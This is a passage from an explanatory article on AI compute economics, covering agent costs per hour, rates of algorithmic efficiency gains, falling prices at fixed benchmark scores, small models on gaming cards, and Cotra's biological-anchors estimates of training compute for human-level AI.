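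| Model | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its performance starts to level off |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

Each model is cheap up to a point, after which extra spending improves its performance less and less. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so each completed task costs about twice as much as each attempt, provided someone can tell which attempts failed. Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. He concluded that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, and that agents will come into practical use later than the trend suggests.

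Ord was careful about the evidence, which covers only a few models. METR may have based the OpenAI prices on those of an older model, so the true costs could be several times lower. His figures also stop at GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours.

If tasks take more compute only because they are longer, the same hardware can still support as many workers. Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a two-hour task should take about twice the compute of a one-hour task, just as it costs twice as much in wages. The number of workers falls only if the AI's cost rises relative to the human's. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but the data it uses to illustrate the argument are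 invented. Ord's hourly rates already account for longer tasks, so they are weak evidence to the contrary.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that new abilities often require a lot of computing per use, but argued that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three. Ord's comparison can't show such declines, because every model in it was among the best available at its release.

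Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since a new ability can start out expensive and soon become cheap. If costs fell at Epoch AI's rate and spending tripled, the number of expert-level workers would grow from 20,000 to between 300,000 and 600,000 after a year. Epoch AI's rate is slower than the fiftyfold fall considered above, but Epoch AI warns that even this rate may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in real use.

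### Agents at work in 2026

OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. This ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't mean each researcher has the equivalent of three more colleagues. OpenAI adds in *The work now within reach* that people still set the research priorities.

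At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of models a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. At Ord's $120 an hour, these sums would pay for 5 and 58 hours of a software engineer's time. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-5 could do a task that takes a person an hour for $1 to $10, while a person would cost $50 to $100. At that rate, $600 a day should buy 60 to 600 hours of human work. If the researchers are getting much less than that, agents must be using far more tokens per useful result than they did on METR's tasks, or using more expensive tokens.

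Most organisations spend much less. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic recently raised its estimate of a developer's token spending from $6 to $13 per active day. Epoch AI cites reports that some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, Meta's agents and chatbots would amount to about 30,000 human-equivalent workers, roughly one for every three employees. The true number is probably lower, because this estimate treats every token as useful work.

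gentic.news reports that in one project at Anthropic, Claude agents worked for 800 hours on an AI safety problem, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. At $120 an hour, 80 hours of their time would cost $9,600. The agents cost about twice as much and ran for ten times as many hours, but closed about four times as much of the gap. The problem had a numerical score, which made it easy to tell which attempts worked, so the agents would probably have less of an advantage on research that is harder to measure.

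## How fast better algorithms lower the hardware needed

The number of AI workers that a given amount of hardware can run depends on how much compute each worker needs, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. Published estimates of how fast it falls range from less than 2x to 60x a year. They differ partly because the rate is uncertain and partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

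Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, due to better methods and not better chips. If an old method needs 9e20 FLOP to reach some test score and a method from two years later needs 1e20, the gain is ninefold, or 3x a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the idea to running a model as well as training it. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

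- Training compute at a fixed score is the FLOP a developer spends to produce a model that reaches it.
- Running compute at a fixed score is the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to answer the questions.
- Price at a fixed score is what a customer pays for those answers. It also depends on chip costs, utilization and profit margins.
- Catch-up delay is the time until a small model matches a large one.

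The compute needed to run a finished AI bears most directly on how much hardware it needs, but there is the least direct data on it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for training halves every 8 months, Dario Amodei's guess of about a 4x improvement a year (halving every 6 months), and an estimate from prices of 3x a year (halving every 7.5 months). These rates are similar, but the first is for training and the last is for running, so they don't confirm each other as well as they seem to.

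### Training compute

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. This estimate, based on rebuilding 15 openly available models, means the compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the accuracy target. An early model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

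The usual figure for language models, 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x using updated data. It also says that the method wrongly treats all companies as having equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate much lower or higher.

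Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before new models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using models that had taken several of the same tests to link the rest. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability grows with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have to multiply training compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, to get the same improvement.

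The estimate of 6x a year depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year and using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives about 9x.

Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, meaning trained partly on a larger model's output. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes them. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, MIRI's researcher tracked the smallest training compute with which any model had yet reached each of a series of scores. That compute fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average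 of 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest estimate came from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, but nobody had improved algorithms that much in a week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B explained the whole result. When the researcher removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstates progress, because newer models are better tuned to the tests and many reason at length before answering.

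The researcher's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He predicted that by September 29, 2026, a model trained with about 1.9e23 FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had needed 3.8e24 FLOP a year earlier. The commenter predicted 3e23 FLOP, 13x less than the original, so the two disagreed more about what the fall would mean than about its size.

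Catch-up rates overstate how fast a company building the world's most capable model can advance, because it has no stronger model to learn from. They are more relevant once a human-level AI exists, because other developers could then train their models on its output.

### Gains that grow with scale

These rates assume that a better algorithm saves the same factor whether a training run is small or large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while looking for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues (2024). They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but all of them together gave only 7.9x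 over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise this to 76x, still far below 22,000x.

The gains were larger at larger scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend continues to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data contributes another 3.7x. Developers adopted it after a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that they had been training models too large for their data. Everything else contributes 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x.

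The largest LSTM in these experiments had about 20 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a slightly different slope would change the total a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, which is too strong for experiments this small.

If the finding holds, the measured rate also depends on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes the design. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, which always need about twice the compute to match them.

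People with little hardware have gained much less. At 1e16 FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 in a decade, compared with a factor of 32 from better chips under Moore's law. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's expectation that a small group could find the algorithm for human-level AI on its own machines, since an excellent algorithm might look ordinary on so little hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if training compute grows too. A developer with a fixed budget would then eventually stop benefiting from new ideas.

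### Price and running compute

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices customers pay to estimate how fast the compute needed to run AI models is falling. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token at the time, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many tokens that each answer is expensive. The table gives the yearly fall in price at a fixed score among models that offered the best value when they were released.

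| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open models | Open models, adjusted for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | – | – |

Anyone with the chips can run an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year. Removing that effect from the fall in open-model prices leaves a drop of roughly 3x a year, which is the best estimate here of how fast the compute needed to run a model falls. It is still a little too high for algorithms alone, because it includes gains from faster code.

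Price declines also varied widely around the average, from 31x a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores to 1.7x for the lowest. When the researchers included open models that weren't the best value, the adjusted price on GPQA Diamond didn't clearly fall.

Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined posted prices with a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7x (95% interval 1.1x to 2.4x). Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the fall came from new models that were more capable for a similar price. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. There was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

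Zhu also couldn't establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But his task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to measure a fall of 13x a year, too few to refute that figure. His price index averages over the whole market, while *The Price of Progress* follows the best-value models, which matter more for estimating the least hardware that will do a job.

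Developers can also lower running compute without a new algorithm, by training a smaller model for longer. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using this method and distillation to cut running compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The paper gives this as one reason the price per token at a fixed score has fallen 9x to 900x a year in some comparisons, much faster than algorithms improved.

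The price of a given level of performance fell faster in 2023 and 2024 than in 2025. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) report in *Densing Law of LLMs* that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 267-fold between January 2023 and late 2024, or about 18x a year. The threefold fall in the cost of a fixed FrontierMath score during 2025 took eight months, a rate of about 5x a year.

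ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, can be used to test these rates. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at a high setting. If the price of matching o3's score falls by 5x to 10x a year, it will be $30 to $120 per puzzle in December 2026. At 31x a year, it will be about $3. A price below $3 would be only weak evidence of faster algorithmic progress, because the first model to reach a score may do so very inefficiently, as Grok 3 did.

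### How long a small model takes to catch up

*Densing Law of LLMs* measures progress by model size. Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's scores. The given model's capability density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

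"Densing Law of LLMs" compared 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density, meaning capability per parameter, doubled every 3.3 months, or about 12x a year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B four months after it came out. If the trend held, a model a tenth the size of today's best would match it in 11 months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a 24 GB gaming card can hold at most 48 billion at 4 bits each. A model 33 times smaller than V4 Pro, which would fit on the card, would match it in about 17 months, by September 2027.

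That date is probably too early. The reference models in the calculation learn from 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on 10 trillion. A model with the same ability then needs less compute to run, but training it takes more, and developers can't keep doubling density this way every few months. The five benchmarks, most of them from 2020 and 2021, are also a poor guide to everything V4 Pro can do.

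### Which methods lower running compute

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms explain most of the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10x efficiency gain each year would make training the newer model roughly a million times more efficient. Their designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. Better data may account for much of the difference, since developers now filter the text they collect and generate more of their own for the tasks they want the model to do. Better data lets a developer train the same model with less compute, but running that model takes as much compute as before. Running compute falls only if the developer trains a smaller model instead.

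Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a large one, the teacher. That output can be text the teacher writes or its probabilities for each next token. The probabilities cover every possible token, so the student learns more from each example than it would from the correct token alone. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which the student couldn't exist without, so it overstates the gain in efficiency.

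Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning, which deletes parts of a finished network, usually lower capability density. The compressed models take less computation to run than the originals, but they lose more ability than their smaller size would explain. So compression can reduce the hardware a task needs even when it lowers the ability per parameter.

Changes in architecture, such as a switch to a mixture-of-experts design, can lower the compute needed to run a model without reducing the memory it needs. Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data makes the model smaller and reduces the compute needed to train it to a given level of performance.

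Reinforcement learning often reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability but increases the compute needed to run it. Developers have a model attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed, which teaches it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more pre-training compute. But these models write many more tokens per answer, so each use takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving in training.

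The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-30B-A3B 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the training compute. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so each token takes 24 times less arithmetic. MIRI's researcher still found it more expensive to use, because the price per token was similar and it generated many more tokens. But it uses less arithmetic overall if it generates fewer than 24 times as many tokens.

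### What fits on one gaming card

At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 15 GB, so it fits on one RTX 4090 with room for a key-value cache. Qwen2.5-72B would take up 36 GB and need two cards. So in 2025, one gaming card could run a model that beat one of the best open models of the previous year.

Comparisons with older models show larger gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, although both took about the same compute to train. It needs about 10 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, while GPT-3 needs 350 GB at 16 bits. LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, an even smaller model, scored at least 25 on Artificial Analysis's 2025 index, where the original GPT-4 scored 21.5. It takes up 2.4 GB at 16 bits, a tenth of the gaming card's memory. Anyone can still download these models, so a gaming card can do at least this well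 in late 2026.

EXAONE seems unlikely to be more useful than GPT-4 in general. The commenter who criticised MIRI's estimate said they had "no idea what's going on with that model". The index heavily weights recent benchmarks and tasks that require tools, which nobody trained models for when OpenAI built GPT-4. EXAONE's score shows that a tiny model can do well on these tests, but not that it could replace GPT-4 in a job.

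### Three rates over several years

Suppose the first human-level AI needs 1e17 FLOP/s to run at human speed, which is the 32-bit speed of 1,200 RTX 4090s. The table shows how far three of the published rates of algorithmic progress would lower this requirement after five years and after three, the time Byrnes allows for improvements.

| Yearly rate | After three years | RTX 4090s | After five years | RTX 4090s |
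|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7e15 FLOP/s | 45 | 4.1e14 FLOP/s | 5 |
| 6x | 4.6e14 FLOP/s | 5.6 | 1.3e13 FLOP/s | 0.15 |
| 16x | 2.4e13 FLOP/s | 0.3 | 9.5e10 FLOP/s | 0.001 |

After five years, the fastest rate gives a requirement more than 4,000 times lower than the slowest. Only the 3x rate comes from running costs. The 6x and 16x rates are for training compute, and applying them to a running requirement assumes that developers use every training gain to cut the compute needed to run a model by the same factor. The Qwen models show why that needn't happen. The 3x rate has a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x, which over five years would lower the requirement by a factor of between 9 and 14,000.

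So even if the first version needed 1,200 cards, Byrnes could still be right that one card is eventually enough. If better algorithms cut the hardware needed by 3x a year, getting there would take six and a half years, well beyond his three. At 6x it would take four years, and at 16x about two and a half.

### Why the fall may stop

The need to store facts may limit how far better algorithms can reduce a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual questions of varying obscurity. Scores rose about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If capability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, scores for models of the same size should have risen about 15 points a year. They rose between 1 and 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

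Models of a given size have become much better at reasoning in the same period, so developers seem to have found better ways to use parameters, but not ways to store more facts in them. This fits the measured limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A small model can look facts up on a disk or the internet, but that takes time, and the model has to know enough to search for the right thing. The 17-month forecast for V4 Pro on a gaming card therefore looks least plausible for tasks that depend on broad knowledge.

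Older algorithms, for problems such as sorting and searching, became harder to improve. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers improved 34% of the known families of algorithms in the 1970s, but a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms were already as fast as theory allows, and in other cases researchers may have used up the easy ideas. This history suggests that progress in AI algorithms will slow at some point, but it doesn't show where, because nobody has proved a minimum amount of computation for human-level reasoning.

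Benchmark tuning can hide such a slowdown. Developers can train a small model on problems that resemble a test, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. He could run one of his contamination checks on nine of them, and six showed signs of contamination. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it removed a large part of the measured fall in price under two of his three statistical treatments. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly and still greatly exaggerate how much better the new ones are. A fairer comparison for small models would use questions written after their release and factual questions that they can't answer by reasoning.

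## Training compute and its ratio to running compute

The compute needed to train a human-level AI depends on how well it learns, as well as on how much compute it needs to run. A network of a given size might need twenty years of experience or millions of years, so every estimate of training compute assumes a learning algorithm.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" using the algorithms of 2020. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her main formula is

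training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Cotra started from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised this to 1e16 for the model because she expected human designs to be less efficient. P is the number of parameters, about 3e14, and K × P^α is the number of training samples, with α around 0.8.

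The horizon length, H, is how many subjective seconds of experience go into each sample before feedback shows whether a change to the model helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to master new skills over months might wait months for it. Horizon length was Cotra's largest uncertainty, and she considered any value from one second to several years plausible.

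Suppose the horizon length H is 32,000 seconds, or almost nine hours. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* put the number of samples at about 1e14. Training then takes 1e16 FLOP per second × 3.2e4 seconds per sample × 1e14 samples, or about 3e34 FLOP, which matches Cotra's median for medium horizons. Cotra also made estimates from other starting points and gave each a weight.

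| Starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 9 hours to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
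| Computation in all of animal evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these amounts is enough.

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then raised the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built the system and profited from it.

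For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had a brain like a tiny worm's, which performs 1e4 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 1e16 seconds, this comes to 1e41 FLOP, which is 1e13 times the lifetime median.

### What critics have said

Cotra's model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this forecast was too late mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 1.3x a year instead of 3x. Counting both better algorithms and growth in actual computing, the compute available for training grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x she expected. When the forecaster John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

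That correction does not change the anchors. Alexander thinks they held up reasonably well, since the extreme ones roughly cancel and leave an average near a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to be confident in either view, because nobody has trained an AI that meets Cotra's definition of transformative.

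Cotra's horizon length is easier to dispute. In *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, puts the requirement a few factors of ten below hers. He expects it to be enough to train a lot on short tasks and a little on long ones, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. Cotra gives an example that supports him. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes but played well in twenty-minute games, because its excellent short-term tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

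*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses experiments that support part of her formula. In reinforcement learning, the compute needed still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent. But the multiplier varied a lot between environments, so the formula may have the right form but give a result that is off by a large factor.

The evolution anchor, which people sometimes treat as an upper bound, may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that it counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would need enough computing power for both.

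### Twenty, or several hundred million

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, estimated a much higher ratio for AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

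Both ratios are measured in copy-years. A copy-year is the compute that one mind uses in a year at human speed. Byrnes counts the whole year, including sleep. Counting only 2,000 working hours would shrink a copy-year by a factor of 4.4 and raise both ratios by the same factor. The comparison is fair either way, and the ratios differ by a factor of more than 10 million.

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copy-years comes from Cotra's report, which combines a brain estimate with scaling laws from machine learning. Byrnes thought Karnofsky had extrapolated it from language models. At 1e16 FLOP/s, running one copy for a year takes 3.2e23 FLOP, so 300 million copy-years take about 1e32 FLOP, which is between Cotra's medians for short and medium horizons. Her lifetime anchor, before she multiplied it by 1,000, is 32 copy-years. Byrnes's ratio is the same comparison with a shorter childhood.

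GPT-4 falls between the two. By Davidson's figures, its training took 3e25 FLOP, and a copy writing 10 tokens per second needs 1e13 FLOP/s, or 3.2e20 FLOP per year. The ratio of training compute to one copy's yearly running compute is therefore about 95,000.

### Chinchilla and the length of childhood

One explanation for the gap comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, and found that when the model doubles in size, the data should double too. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with about the same compute.

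Training compute therefore grows with the square of model size, while compute per token grows in proportion to model size. For a model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter and runs at 10 tokens per second, the ratio in copy-years is its parameter count divided by about 5 million. That gives 95,000 for a model with 500 billion parameters and 190 million for one with 1e15. So a brain-sized network trained this way would have a ratio close to Karnofsky's.

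The same rule suggests that people die long before they have learned all their brains could hold. If each of 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should train on 2e15 tokens, which would take over 6 million years at 10 tokens per second. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, has argued along these lines that evolution couldn't give early humans such long lives, because they would have died of other causes first.

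Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. The 10 GB that he thinks a brain stores would fit in about 22 billion parameters, which would need only 1,400 years of experience at the same rate. He also thinks the explanation fits poorly with evidence that people's skills plateau, though ageing complicates that evidence. He sees little reason to expect a rule measured on transformers to hold even approximately for the cortex.

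Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) drew opposite conclusions from Chinchilla. One argued that experience is hard for an animal to get, so brains evolved to be larger than they would otherwise need to be, and a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain. Another replied that a large network learns faster from the same data, and that people are intelligent because they learn fast.

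They also disagreed about how much data people learn from. If the senses deliver a million bits per second, a person takes in 1e15 bits in 32 years. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, at no more than 20 bits each, contain at most 6e12 bits. By this estimate, people take in more data than GPT-3 did. However, much of that data is repetitive, and Helen Keller became a writer without sight or hearing.

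Byrnes says he has no great answer beyond "different algorithms are different". At his upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s, twenty years of learning take 6.3e22 FLOP, about a fifth of what GPT-3's training took. He concludes that if a gaming PC can run such an AI, people could also train one on hardware that nobody can trace. He doubts that this matters much for regulation, because he expects trained models to leak eventually, and modifying a leaked model takes far less compute than training a new one.

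### Trading one budget for the other

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak estimated that, at 2022 prices, a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $50 billion to train and $100 to $1,000 per hour to run when doing a person's work. With 100 trillion parameters, it would cost $5 trillion to train and $1,000 to $10,000 per hour to run.

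To see how much extra data a smaller, cheaper model needs, we can use a formula that researchers at Epoch AI fitted to the Chinchilla results in 2024:

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. By this formula, a model half Chinchilla's size reaches the same loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training takes 7.7e23 FLOP instead of 5.9e23, or 30% more, but each token afterwards takes half as much compute.

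Running the smaller model saves enough compute to offset its extra training after 2.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's services processed 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, or 2.5 trillion about every three hours. Shrinking the model further, to a quarter of Chinchilla's size, takes five times the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data is enough to match Chinchilla's performance.

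Developers can also train a model with less compute and use more to run it. Suppose longer reasoning improves a model as much as ten times more pre-training would, as it seems to have done for early reasoning models on some tests. Under Chinchilla's rule, ten times the training compute would go into a model 3.2 times as large, which would need 3.2 times as much compute per token. If the smaller model instead reasons for ten times as many tokens, each answer takes about three times as much compute as the larger model's would, but the developer avoids 90% of the training compute. This saves compute overall if few people use the model, but not if it runs a popular service. Longer reasoning also can't make up for less training when the model fails a problem however long it works.

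### Forecasts and real training runs

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5e26. The leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, seem to have no public estimates of training compute, so the largest run so far may have used much more than Grok 4's.

Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime at Cotra's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, and 8,000 times as much as a brain uses in twenty years at Byrnes's estimate. If Byrnes is right about the brain, developers have had enough compute for years and lack only the algorithm.

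Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing newer models with them requires adjusting for algorithmic progress since then. At 3x a year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times the lifetime median, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy. This makes the lifetime anchor look less likely for AI that learns the way current models do, although Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm. The short-horizon median is still about 80 times higher than Grok 4's adjusted figure.

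If algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, a training run of 1.9e29 FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 1e34 FLOP in 2020. That is a third of the median requirement for medium horizons, to which Cotra gave the most weight. At 2x a year, the run would be equivalent to 2e32 FLOP, or 1/150 of that median.

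## How much of a chip's capacity the software uses

The number of chips a model needs depends on utilization, the share of each chip's peak speed that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. Engineers usually measure it as model FLOPs utilization, which they can calculate from a program's speed without reading any counters on the chip. For training,

utilization = tokens per second per chip × 6 × active parameters ÷ peak FLOP/s of the chip

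Training a model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to process the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running a finished model takes only the first 2. A model with 37 billion active parameters therefore takes 2.2e11 FLOP per training token, so an H100 that trains it on 1,500 tokens per second does 3.3e14 useful FLOP/s. The chip's 16-bit peak is 9.9e14 FLOP/s, so its utilization is 34%.

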